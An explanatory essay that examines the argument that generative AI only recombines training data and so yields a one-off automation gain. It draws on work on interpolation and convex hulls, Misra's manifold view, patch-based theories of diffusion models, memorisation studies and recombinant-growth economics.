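# Innovation or recombination: what generative AI produces and what it is worth

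## The argument that AI automates rather than innovates

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code, molecules and other outputs after training on many examples. Economists, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether it makes anything new or only rearranges what people had already made or discovered. Much economic forecasting depends on the answer. The economist Diane Coyle reports in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that GDP grows by between 2.4% and 15.4% a year in a recent set of scenarios from the AI company Anthropic. One common reason for expecting the low end is that a technology that can only rearrange known things will make them cheaper, but the gains will then stop because it can't create the new products and industries that growth depends on.

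Written out in steps, the reasoning goes:

1. A generative model interpolates over its training data: its answers lie between or among the examples.
2. Its outputs therefore recombine known patterns.
3. Genuine innovation needs more than recombination.
4. Lasting economic value comes from genuine innovation.

Therefore generative AI automates known work, and its value is a limited, one-off gain.

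In this argument, the gain from automation is one-off. A building that replaces its elevator operators with push buttons saves their wages every year from then on, but it cannot make the same saving again. Output rises to a higher level, then grows no faster than before. New ideas are supposed to raise output repeatedly, since one idea can lead to the next.

### How a generative model is trained

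Premise 1 is a claim about training. A language model, the kind of generative model behind chatbots, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers begin with an enormous amount of text. For GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020 and now long obsolete, this text was a scrape of much of the web, all of Wikipedia, two large collections of scanned books and some other internet text. *Ghost Framing Theory* (2026) counts nearly 500 billion tokens in total.

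The training program takes a stretch of this text and uses the model to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It then compares those probabilities with the token that really did come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token: 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program nudges the model's internal numbers, its parameters, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and moves on to more text. (Image generators usually train on a different exercise, removing noise that engineers have added to pictures, but the dispute about them is the same.)

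To produce text, the software computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token at random according to them, appends it, and repeats. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. It also makes new wording very easy to produce. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are around 10^94 possible strings of twenty tokens, and 500 billion tokens of training text can contain at most 5 × 10^11 of them. Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, but most longer outputs are sentences that nobody had written before. The dispute is over whether anything besides the wording is new.

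Developers now add a later stage of training by reward. The model makes many attempts at a task, human raters or a checker score them, and the training program raises the probability of whatever led to high scores. A checker is a program or experiment that determines whether an output is correct, such as a set of tests for code or software that verifies mathematical proofs. Training by reward complicates premise 1, because the model writes the attempts itself. A defender of the premise can answer that the attempts still start from patterns in human text. That seems right, but a long series of rewarded steps can take the model far from those patterns, and how far is an empirical question.

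### Invention, innovation and automation

An invention is a new idea or device. Economists use "innovation" to mean putting an invention into use or on the market. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their co-workers showed that part of a bacterial immune system, known as CRISPR, could serve as a programmable tool for cutting DNA. Innovation came much later, when British regulators approved the first CRISPR-based treatment, for two inherited blood disorders, in November 2023.

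Automation means having a machine do a task that people already knew how to do, such as operating an elevator. Economists usually distinguish it from augmentation, in which workers keep the task and get better at it. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, warns against inferring the effect on jobs from this distinction alone, because when a product gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that making it takes more workers than before.

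The difference between invention and innovation is a problem for this argument. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) follow a new product from the first idea through screening, testing and customer research to its spread through the market. They argue that generative AI can ease a bottleneck at one stage while tightening another. A model might therefore add a lot to the economy by speeding up testing, even if it produces no new ideas, and excellent ideas might add little if a later stage is the bottleneck.

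"Genuine innovation" means different things in premises 3 and 4. In premise 3 it refers to how original an idea is, which makes the premise a claim about invention. In premise 4 it has to cover whatever creates lasting value, and originality is a poor guide to that. Metal cargo boxes were not new when the trucking businessman Malcom McLean began shipping freight in them in 1956, yet the container went on to transform world trade. Coyle similarly complains that most studies of the economics of AI examine how far the technology will raise productivity and few examine what the productivity will be for, although growth consists in satisfying people's needs and wants. An idea can do that without being very original. The argument needs one meaning of "innovation" that makes both premises true, and such a meaning is hard to find.

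### Who has put the argument forward

Ada Lovelace wrote in her 1843 notes on a memoir about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Alan Turing (1950) replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He also argued that people believe machines never surprise us because they wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

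The best-known modern phrase for this argument, "stochastic parrot", comes from a paper that argued language models do not understand language. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They argued that language pairs form with meaning and that the training text contains only form, so readers supply any meaning they find in the output. As evidence they cited experiments on the models of the day, in which researchers removed accidental cues from language tests and showed that high scores had not reflected comprehension. They also worried about bias, misuse and text for which no one is accountable. The section that defines the term contains no claim about invention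 or growth.

The phrase has since come to stand for a general verdict on these models. Emily Bender has defended its original sense in public, including in a debate with OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* presents as a dispute over whether chatbots understand. A reader can agree with Bender entirely on that question and still reject premise 3, because a valid proof is valid even if the program that found it doesn't understand the symbols.

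Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, came much closer to the current argument. In March 2025 he published *The Einstein AI model*, a response to an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted a century's worth of discoveries within five to ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He wrote that language models were mostly doing "manifold filling". The manifold is the curved surface on which realistic data are supposed to lie within the space of all possible data. Filling it means supplying the missing points between things that people already know. Wolf argued that breakthroughs need someone to ask a question nobody has asked, or to suppose that the textbooks are wrong, as Copernicus did about the earth and the sun. He had himself been an excellent student who could predict the exam questions, but then found he was a mediocre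 researcher. That June he told Fortune (2025) that "asking the question is the hard part" in science.

Wolf also cites CRISPR as a breakthrough of the required kind, but the example weakens his argument. He says biologists had regarded it as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, until Doudna and Charpentier saw 25 years later that it could be something else. In fact, researchers first noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987 and demonstrated their immune function only in 2007, five years before the gene-editing result. Biologists were already editing genes with clumsier tools, so the discovery applied a newly understood mechanism to an existing aim, which can fairly be called recombination.

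Wolf also addresses the obvious counterexamples. He considered Move 37, a startling move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to be still a top student's answer to a question that the rules of Go had posed. He predicted that AI would soon write at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, but said that this would not count either. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, which is consistent with his position. He would count something on the scale of inventing Go itself, or opening a new field of mathematics by linking two that had seemed unrelated.

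Setting the bar that high makes premise 3 easier to accept but premise 4 much harder. Wolf estimates that such shifts happen once or twice a year and thinks they account for most scientific progress. Perhaps they do, but most new products, drugs and machines come from more modest work, and a defender of the argument would have to show that this work adds nothing lasting. Wolf also does not treat the limit as permanent. He blames the way developers train and test models, qualifies his forecast with "if we just continue on current trends", and asks for benchmarks that reward a model for questioning its own training data.

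Economists have also started from this picture. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, assumes that AI answers questions precisely within some range of known facts and is unreliable outside it. For example, if doctors know the effects of a drug at 10 mg and at 50 mg, an AI tool can predict the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. Gans calls this a modelling assumption and supports it with what he takes to be the prevailing view, citing the parrots paper and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. The paper is therefore not independent evidence for premise 1.

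Two things in his paper count against the conclusion. Gans lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a case of interpolation, which would mean that interpolation can be very valuable. And in his model, AI that only interpolates still leads scientists to attempt more novel research once it is capable enough. Also, the drug example is clear because it has a single dimension. Everyone can see that 30 lies between 10 and 50, but it is much less clear what lies between two proofs.

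Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, is the most energetic advocate of premise 4. On the World Economic Forum's Davos podcast in 2026, he said that if people had done nothing but automate since 1800, they would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, antibiotics or computers, because most material progress comes from "new and previously inconceivable things". DLD reports that at a conference in Munich in 2025 he contrasted the automatic elevator, which only replaced its operators, with the telescope, which opened up new science, and said that automation alone runs into diminishing returns. In Info-Tech's *Our Guest Carl Benedikt Frey Discusses*, he applies this argument to AI and expects some boost to productivity, but one that is smaller than many people hope and possibly "very short lived".

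Frey's main precedent is the computer. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he notes that American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the surge faded. For late 2025, he cites productivity growth of just 0.2% over the year, on a measure that excludes gains from working people and machines harder. This low figure is some evidence against a boom already being under way, but it doesn't show whether one would last.

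The precedent of the personal computer and the internet fits premise 4 less neatly than Frey's elevator does. On the podcast he called them "a tool for innovation", yet they gave only about a decade of faster growth. He blames institutions: academics who must publish or perish spread themselves over more projects, and a new drug has to get through expensive clinical trials however quickly someone thinks of it. If he is right, a technology can help people invent and still fail to deliver lasting growth, so the originality of what AI produces would not settle its economic value. Frey expects modest growth if firms use AI only to automate, and he thinks large firms lean that way because they want to do what they already do at lower cost, but he calls the outcome a choice.

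### The main lines of reply

The oldest reply is that people recombine too, so premise 3 is false. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) traces this view through the economist Joseph Schumpeter's "new combinations" and Einstein's "combinatorial play", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed it in a tweet that Josh Tyson quotes in *LLM?*: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". A second reply is that AI systems have already found protein structures and mathematical proofs that nobody had before, whatever one calls the process that produced them. A third accepts that AI automates but denies that the gain must be one-off, because machines can take over research too. In the growth model of *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), AI that generates knowledge by itself raises the long-run growth rate, provided that new knowledge arrives in proportion to the existing stock.

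## What it means for a model to interpolate

Whether generative models interpolate and therefore recombine known patterns (premises 1 and 2) depends on what "interpolate" means. In Gans's drug example, the effects of 10 mg and 50 mg doses are known, so estimating the effect of 30 mg is interpolation and estimating the effect of 100 mg is extrapolation.

A guess about a 30 mg dose seems safer than one about 100 mg, and Gans gives a formula for how much safer. He places questions along a line and assumes the true answer drifts at random from each question to the next. Between two known answers a distance X apart, the variance of the best guess (a measure of its uncertainty) is d(X − d)/X, where d is the distance to the nearer one. If distance is measured in milligrams and the known doses are 10 mg and 50 mg, the variance at 30 mg is 20 × 20 / 40 = 10. Beyond the last known dose, only one known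 answer constrains the guess and the variance is d. At 100 mg, that is 50.

At 60 mg, however, the variance is 10, the same as at 30 mg. A guess about 55 mg is safer than one about 30 mg, although 55 mg lies outside the tested range. In this model, the distance from the tested doses matters, and crossing the edge of the range makes no difference by itself.

The comparison changes again for someone who knows the shape of the curve. The effect of many drugs levels off at high doses, and a pharmacologist who knows this may predict the effect of 100 mg quite well. Language models can sometimes do something similar. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), researchers gave a language model a few points from a bell-shaped curve and asked for the height of the curve at much larger inputs. The right answer is close to zero, and the model gave it for all three curves tested. This is modest evidence, since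 a model that answered zero whenever it was unsure would also have passed.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

In more than one dimension, "between" needs a definition, and the usual one is being inside the convex hull. The hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. For pins stuck in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new example as interpolation if it falls inside the hull of the training examples and as extrapolation otherwise. They argue that by this definition modern neural networks practically never interpolate.

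Their main theoretical support is a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of the N samples if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly falls outside if N is below that. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion samples. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

The theorem as stated is wrong, and the mistake makes the argument it supports look weaker than it is. If a new point x lies in the hull, it is a weighted average of the samples. The same weighted average of the dot products of x with the samples is |x|², so at least one sample s must have x·s ≥ |x|². By Thales's theorem, x then lies in the smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to s. That ball has at most half the radius of the ball the samples are drawn from, and so at most 1/2^d of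 its volume. Each of the N samples gives one such smaller ball, so the chance that a new point falls inside the hull is at most N/2^d. With 11 trillion samples in 100 dimensions, that is less than one in 100 quadrillion.

The figure of 2^(d/2) concerns how many points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the others. Each of the N points has a chance of at most N/2^d of doing so, so the expected number of such points is at most N²/2^d, which stays small until N approaches 2^(d/2). The chance that one new point falls inside the hull becomes substantial only at a far larger N. According to *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019), this chance approaches e^(−x) when N grows as (d/2x)^(d/2). Setting x = 1 and d = 100 gives a 37% chance with 50^50 samples, or roughly 10^85. The formula is exact only in the limit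 of many dimensions, but 10^85 is some 100,000 times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a small error hardly matters.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real photographs, which aren't distributed like random points in a ball. They ran about a million training images and 100,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, through a trained image-recognition network that represents each picture as 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

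Even if the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, that doesn't help here, because the dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing the whole manifold. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, but a new point on it always lies outside the polygon formed by the points already there.

This makes premise 1 false, strictly speaking, since models regularly give good answers for points outside the hull. But that does little to help the models' defenders, because adding a little random noise to a photograph also almost always puts it outside the hull, and nobody would call the result an invention.

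*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) nevertheless uses the hull as a limit on what language models can do for science. It defines a horizon beyond which a model is unreliable. One way a task can lie beyond it is by requiring an output outside the convex hull of the "support" of the training distribution. If the support means the examples used in training, nearly every ordinary task lies beyond the horizon, including many that models do well. If it means everything that the sources of the data could have produced, an ordinary new photograph lies inside the hull, but nobody knows what else does. The definition also describes the model as a "statistical interpolator" with no capacity to extrapolate. That claim is the one in dispute, so the horizon can't serve as evidence for it.

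### Staying on the manifold

Most people who say that models interpolate mean something looser, like Wolf's "manifold filling". *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), a reply to Balestriero and his co-authors, accepts their facts about high dimensions but not their conclusion. A network may reduce its inputs to a few internal quantities and interpolate among those, even if its full internal activity looks like extrapolation.

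The circle shows why this could be right. Describing each point on the rim by its angle, instead of its horizontal and vertical position, puts a new point between two old ones again. So the same answer can be interpolation in one set of coordinates and extrapolation in another. To test the claim, a researcher would have to fix the internal coordinates before seeing the model's answers, then check whether the model fails on points outside the range of its training examples in those coordinates. If it succeeds there, the claim is false for that model. If the researcher chooses the coordinates afterward, there will usually be some in which the model interpolated.

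Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has developed the manifold account furthest. "Right now these models navigate, they do not create", he said in an October interview, *Columbia CS Professor* (2025). In a later one, AI + a16z's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), he asked listeners to imagine a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every token that could come next. After the word "protein", most of the probability falls on "synthesis" and "shake", and each leads to a very different row. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table would have more rows than there are electrons in all the galaxies, so a model can only be a compressed approximation of it. On his account, the manifold is the small, structured part of all possible text that people have written. The model moves along it, updating its probabilities as the prompt supplies evidence,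 but can't make a new one.

Misra's experiments are much more precise than this picture. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on puzzles with a known right answer. In one, a hidden rule matches each of 20 symbols with a different one of 20 outputs, and the model sees the pairs one at a time. After 15 pairs, it should give each of the five unused outputs a probability of one fifth for the next symbol. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such rules and the training set contained only 100,000 examples, so memorizing particular rules hardly helped. Averaged over 2,000 new rules, the uncertainty in the model's predictions differed from the exact answer by between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a bit.

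A crude version of premise 1 doesn't fit this result well. The transformer had learned a procedure, eliminating outputs already taken, and the procedure worked on rules the model had never seen. The new rules came from the same family as the old ones, so a defender of the premise can still call this interpolation. But then "interpolation" includes learning a general method and applying it correctly to new cases, which many people would call reasoning.

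Misra uses the same results to argue that models are limited, because Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, only moves probability among hypotheses that the learner already has. If a hypothesis starts at zero, no evidence can raise it. This is a good argument when the list of hypotheses is known, as it is in the puzzle, but nobody has such a list for a model trained on much of the web. A language model also ordinarily gives every token some probability above zero, so a startling new theory is at worst very improbable. In the paper, "manifold" refers to a curve in the network's internal numbers that tracks how uncertain the model is, but in the interviews it refers to more or less everything that people have written down. The accuracy of the experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that models can't leave the manifold in this second sense.

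In *Language models*, Misra (2025) wrote that a model trained only on physics from before 1915 could connect existing results creatively but "will never derive Einstein's relativity". This claim is testable, since a model that did derive relativity from that training would refute it.

Smaller achievements seem unable to refute Misra's view that models stay within the manifold. In March 2026 his interviewer, the investor Martin Casado, asked him about the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had just used language models to help solve a problem about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Misra replied that this confirmed his view, because the mathematics was already "well represented in the manifolds" and the models only had to find the right connection. But he had not said beforehand which results the manifold contained,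 and if it contains whatever a model turns out to find, his claim is true by definition. He did give one reason that could be checked. By his account, the models solved case after case and then got stuck, and Knuth had to produce the general solution. If that is the test, a model that finishes such a proof without help has left the manifold, and AI systems have since done this.

### Staying within the training distribution

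Machine-learning researchers more often speak of the training distribution, the pattern of probabilities from which the examples come. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses it to define interpolation precisely. The paper considers all models of a given type that agree on every text the training distribution can produce. It then measures how much their predictions can disagree on a text at distance δ from the nearest text the distribution can produce. At δ = 0 they can't disagree, and this is interpolation. The possible disagreement grows with δ because the training data don't determine which model is right.

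Measuring how far tasks are from a model's training text makes interpolation a matter of degree, which is an improvement. It also makes it possible to test the claim that a model is confined to its training distribution. If a researcher chooses the measure of distance in advance, and the model's accuracy doesn't fall as tasks get farther from its training text, then the model isn't confined to that distribution in any sense that matters.

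Without a measure of distance, the claim easily becomes true by definition again. Almost any sentence had some tiny probability of appearing on the web. If all such sentences count as part of the distribution, nothing a model writes could fall outside it. Training by reward also changes the distribution, so an output that was very unusual before that training may be typical afterward.

If many models fit the training data equally well but disagree everywhere else, something other than the data determines what a particular model does outside that data. Researchers have worked out in some detail what that is for image generators.

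### How a model makes an image that is not in its data

Most image generators are diffusion models. Engineers add random noise to an image in many small steps until only static is left, then train a network to reverse the process. Given a noisy picture, the network computes how each pixel should change to make the picture more probable. To create an image, the program starts from fresh static and repeatedly applies these changes until the noise is gone.

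A network that learned this task perfectly could not make anything new. Every noisy picture in training began as one of a finite number of images, so the ideal direction is an average of the directions towards all of those images, each weighted by the probability that the noisy picture came from it.

The simplest case has one pixel and two training images, black (−1) and white (+1). Suppose the pixel has the value 0.2 and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The probability that the pixel started out white is then 69%, so it moves towards white. Even if it stayed at 0.2, that probability would be 98% by the time the variance had dropped to 0.1. Moving towards white raises the probability faster still, which moves the pixel even closer, until it is exactly white. (This leaves out a rescaling step that real systems include.) With a full-sized picture and a million training images, the process also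 ends at an exact copy of one of them.

Real diffusion models sometimes copy, but usually they don't. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality must come from failing to meet the training objective perfectly. They trace this failure to two features of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. One is locality, meaning that each pixel's update at each step depends only on the patch of the picture around it. The other is shift symmetry, meaning that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it is in the picture, because the filters are the same everywhere.

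Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best that any network could do under these two constraints. The formula is like the one for the perfect network, but with patches in place of whole images. Each pixel moves towards a weighted average of the central pixels of training patches, which can come from any position in any training image. Each patch's weight is the probability that the pixel's surroundings came from it. The feedback still makes one patch dominate, but it does so separately in each neighbourhood, so distant parts of the picture can end up with patches from different images. They proved that if the process settles, every pixel in the finished picture exactly equals the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

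Their smallest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect network could produce only those two. A network restricted to patches of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 by 3 block around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels thick satisfy that rule. There are about 4.9 million such striped pictures on a grid 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join, and they are only a small part of what the rule allows.

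This example also shows that premise 2 doesn't depend on premise 1. The convex hull of an all-black image and an all-white one contains only uniform shades of grey, so every striped picture lies outside it and is, in the strict sense, an extrapolation. Yet every striped picture is also pure recombination, because it consists only of black patches and white patches from the training set. Refuting premise 1 with convex hulls therefore doesn't refute premise 2.

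To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli gave it and a trained network the same starting static and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel, using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. On four standard collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and celebrity faces), the best version of the theory had a median r² between about 0.9 and 0.96. This is very good for a formula that involves no training, though they first had to measure on the trained networks how large a patch matters at each stage of the process.

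When trained models drew trousers with three legs or shirts with three sleeves, the formula often predicted the same garment with the same mistake. In the last stages of generation, the relevant patch is less than about five pixels wide, so the computation for one trouser leg uses no information about how many legs the picture already has.

But the theory covers only modest networks and tiny pictures. Most modern generators also use attention, which lets every part of an image affect every other part and so breaks the assumption of locality. For one such network, trained on the everyday objects, the median r² fell to 0.77, though a formula for pure memorisation reached only 0.48 on the same pictures. Kamb and Ganguli found that the network with attention often seemed to turn the patchwork their formula predicted into a coherent object, and they have no theory of how it does this.

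*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the idea to diffusion models that work on discrete tokens instead of shades of colour. For models that scramble tokens by replacing them at random, locality and shift symmetry again yield an exact theory. For masked diffusion models, which hide tokens and fill them back in, the proposed explanation needs further assumptions about the network and its training. So there is good evidence for patchwork in small image models, and some evidence that other models need a different or fuller explanation.

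### Copying and composing in language models

The puzzle about memorisation applies to language models too. A particular run of fifty words usually appears only once in the training text. A model that fitted that text perfectly would give the word that followed the run a probability of one, and would reproduce the rest of the document.

Real models copy far less. Freethought Blogs' *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?* recounts an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which slightly more than 1% of a language model's output copied its training data word for word. Removing duplicated passages from the data cut that share about tenfold, which suggests that models mostly memorise passages that appear many times in the data.

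Word-for-word matching misses paraphrases, and a model that only reworded its sources would still be a kind of copier. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for copying of meaning. They used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models whose training text is public, and searched all of that text for the passages closest in meaning to what the models wrote. They compared the similarity scores with those of human writing that was not in the training text.

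The results give some support to both sides of the debate. The models drew on their training data over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested. But when SmolLM continued a human-written document, its text was about as far from the training data as the human writing was. Without a prompt, the models stayed closer to their training data, but in nearly every case they moved away from it as the passage got longer. Later training to follow instructions increased novelty, and this held when Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers, so nonsense answers don't explain the increase. These models are tiny by current standards. The method also can't distinguish a new idea from a new topic, since it detects only whether some similar passage exists.

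Misra's first experiment with language models is an example of composition. In 2020 he wanted cricket fans to be able to question a large database of statistics in plain English, so he invented a small query language for it that could not have been in GPT-3's training data. He put a few questions in the prompt with their translations into this language, and GPT-3 then translated new questions correctly, combining a general skill at translation with a new vocabulary. In the interview for AI + a16z, he said the probability of the right tokens rose with each example. ESPN began using the system in 2021.

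In other experiments, models fail to compose, often because of the network's design. Agarwal and colleagues gave models 16 pairs of symbols, then repeated some of the first symbols and asked for their partners. A transformer was right every time. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, was trained on the same task with a similar number of parameters and got 0.5% right, the same as guessing. In the puzzle about hidden rules, a still simpler network without any such mechanism also did far worse than the transformer. The three-legged trousers are a similar failure, because a purely local network cannot count legs. What a model can combine therefore depends on both its training data and whether the network can carry out the steps that the combination requires.

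### What survives of premises 1 and 2

Premise 1 holds up best in a weak form, which is that a model becomes less reliable as a task gets farther from its training data. This gives no reason to expect a sudden limit at any particular distance. In Gans's model, too, uncertainty grows steadily past the last known dose. The rate at which reliability falls will depend on the network, the training by reward and whether a checker can catch the errors, so it needs to be measured for each model and task.

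Premise 2 is stronger. It is close to literally true for small image models, and the language models that Davydov et al. tested relied on their sources more than they seemed to. But it doesn't specify the size of the pieces. As Freethought Blogs points out, a text that took one sentence each from Dickens, Shakespeare and Twain would be regurgitation, but one that took a word from each would be ordinary English. Premise 2 is false for most of what models write if the pieces are whole sentences, and true of every novel and physics paper if they are words. To get from premise 2 to premise 3, a defender has to name a size of piece at which models only recombine and human inventors do something more.

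## Recombination as a source of new ideas

Many economists think human inventors also work by combining things that already exist. If they are right, a machine that only recombines is doing what inventors do.

Economists often trace the idea to Schumpeter, who described economic development as the work of entrepreneurs carrying out "new combinations". In *The Theory of Economic Development*, first published in 1911, he listed five kinds: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of materials and a new way of organising an industry. Several of these need no new technical idea, so he was mostly describing innovation rather than invention. McLean's shipping containers would qualify. Schumpeter didn't count more of the same as a new combination, writing that however many mail coaches you add, you will never get a railway. Much later, economists built a formal model of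 the stronger claim that ideas themselves are combinations of older ideas.

### Weitzman's arithmetic

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by cross-pollinating old ones. In his model, researchers take two existing ideas and spend money trying to join them. Some attempts succeed, and each success becomes an idea they can combine with others.

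One of his examples is Edison's electric lighting. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) recounts that Edison said he got the idea of a domestic lighting network by combining his "electric candle", the light bulb, with the gas distribution system. Gas companies already sent fuel from a central works through mains under the streets and metered it in each building. Edison's Pearl Street station, which opened in Manhattan in 1882, did the same with electric current. He developed the bulb through a similar search, trying thousands of materials as the filament.

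With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. Clancy (2021), in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, supposes that 1% of pairs work. The first 100 ideas then yield 49 new ones, and those 149 ideas yield another 61. Growth looks unremarkable for a few rounds, but by the sixth there are more than 150 million untested pairs. If each test cost $1 million, the entire 2020 output of the United States, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. From then on, the number of ideas hardly matters, because nobody can afford to test more than a small share of the pairs. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

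Premise 3 is false in this model, but that only partly helps the case for generative AI. A program that only proposes combinations adds to a set that is already too large to test. It would help much more if it made tests cheaper or predicted which pairs are worth testing.

### Predicting which combinations are worth testing

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a model around such predictions before modern chatbots existed. They count combinations of any size, not only pairs, so a researcher with access to n ideas has 2^n possible combinations. Ten ideas give 1,024 combinations and twenty give about a million. Clancy points out that 266 ideas give about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

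In the model, a researcher's discoveries are proportional to (Z^θ − 1)/θ, where Z is the number of possible combinations and θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the researcher can search them. As θ approaches 0, the expression approaches the logarithm of Z, so discoveries grow only in proportion to the number of ideas the researcher has. Agrawal and his co-authors associate this case with purely local search, in which the researcher starts from a combination that works and changes one component at a time.

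Suppose a better search tool raises θ from 0 to 0.1. For a researcher with 10 ideas, the value of the expression rises from 6.9 to 10. For one with 100 ideas, it rises from 69 to 10,230. Better search would therefore help modestly in a young field and enormously in a crowded one. Nobody has measured θ, though, so these figures only illustrate the formula.

Agrawal and his co-authors expected AI to raise θ. Their examples include Atomwise, whose software predicts which molecules are worth investigating as drugs, and Deep Genomics, whose software predicts what a change in DNA will do inside a cell. Programs like these may interpolate in the loose sense, estimating the value of an untested combination from the results of tested ones. They may still lead a chemist to a molecule that nobody has made, which would be an invention even though premise 1 is true.

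The model also assumes a limit on what AI can do. Agrawal and his co-authors assume that θ eventually falls back to zero because the number of combinations will overwhelm any search tool. AI then speeds up discovery for a time but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. One technical reason they give for this assumption is that growth would accelerate without bound if θ stayed even slightly above zero. The model is therefore not evidence about how long a boost from AI would last.

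Some evidence suggests that new combinations are predictable. *The Language of Innovation* describes a machine-learning system that learned from patent records sorted into about 7,000 kinds of technology and predicted which pairs of kinds would appear together for the first time. But predicting which pairs inventors will patent is easier than predicting which will be valuable.

### What patents and papers show

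The US Patent Office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, some as specific as 505/160, which covers measuring and testing devices that use superconductors above 30 kelvin. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) used the codes to study patents granted between 1790 and 2010. Of these patents, 77% carry at least two codes. About 60% introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and this share barely changed in almost 200 years. New codes, by contrast, became much rarer after about 1870. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention now proceeds almost entirely by combining existing technologies.

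The codes probably exaggerate how much invention is recombination. When the Patent Office creates a new code, examiners also apply it to older patents that fit, so a technology looks as old as its earliest example, even if nobody thought of it as a separate technology until much later. A list of codes can also describe an invention only in terms of the list, so even a radical invention looks like a combination. As with words and sentences, almost everything is recombination if the pieces are small enough. In a preprint of the same study, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) mention the patent for recombinant DNA, the gene-splicing method that helped to found the biotechnology industry. The patent has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class.

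The preprint also shows that inventors don't choose combinations at random. If they did, they would almost never repeat one, yet 40% of patents reuse an earlier combination. Knowing which combinations to try is evidently a large part of an inventor's skill.

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, also used patents, and found that unfamiliar components and combinations led to less useful inventions on average, but that the results varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs. He measured familiarity by how often and how recently earlier patents had used the same components and the same combination. Older uses had less weight, so that one from five years earlier counted 37% as much as a new one. He measured usefulness by the number of later patents that cited the invention.

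Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose a familiar project always produces something worth 2, and an unfamiliar one produces something worth 15 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The familiar project is worth more on average, 2 compared with 1.5. But a laboratory that can try ten of either kind and needs only the best result should choose the unfamiliar ones, because at least one of them has a 65% chance of succeeding. Unusual combinations can therefore be worth trying even if most of them are bad, provided the results can be checked easily and reliably.

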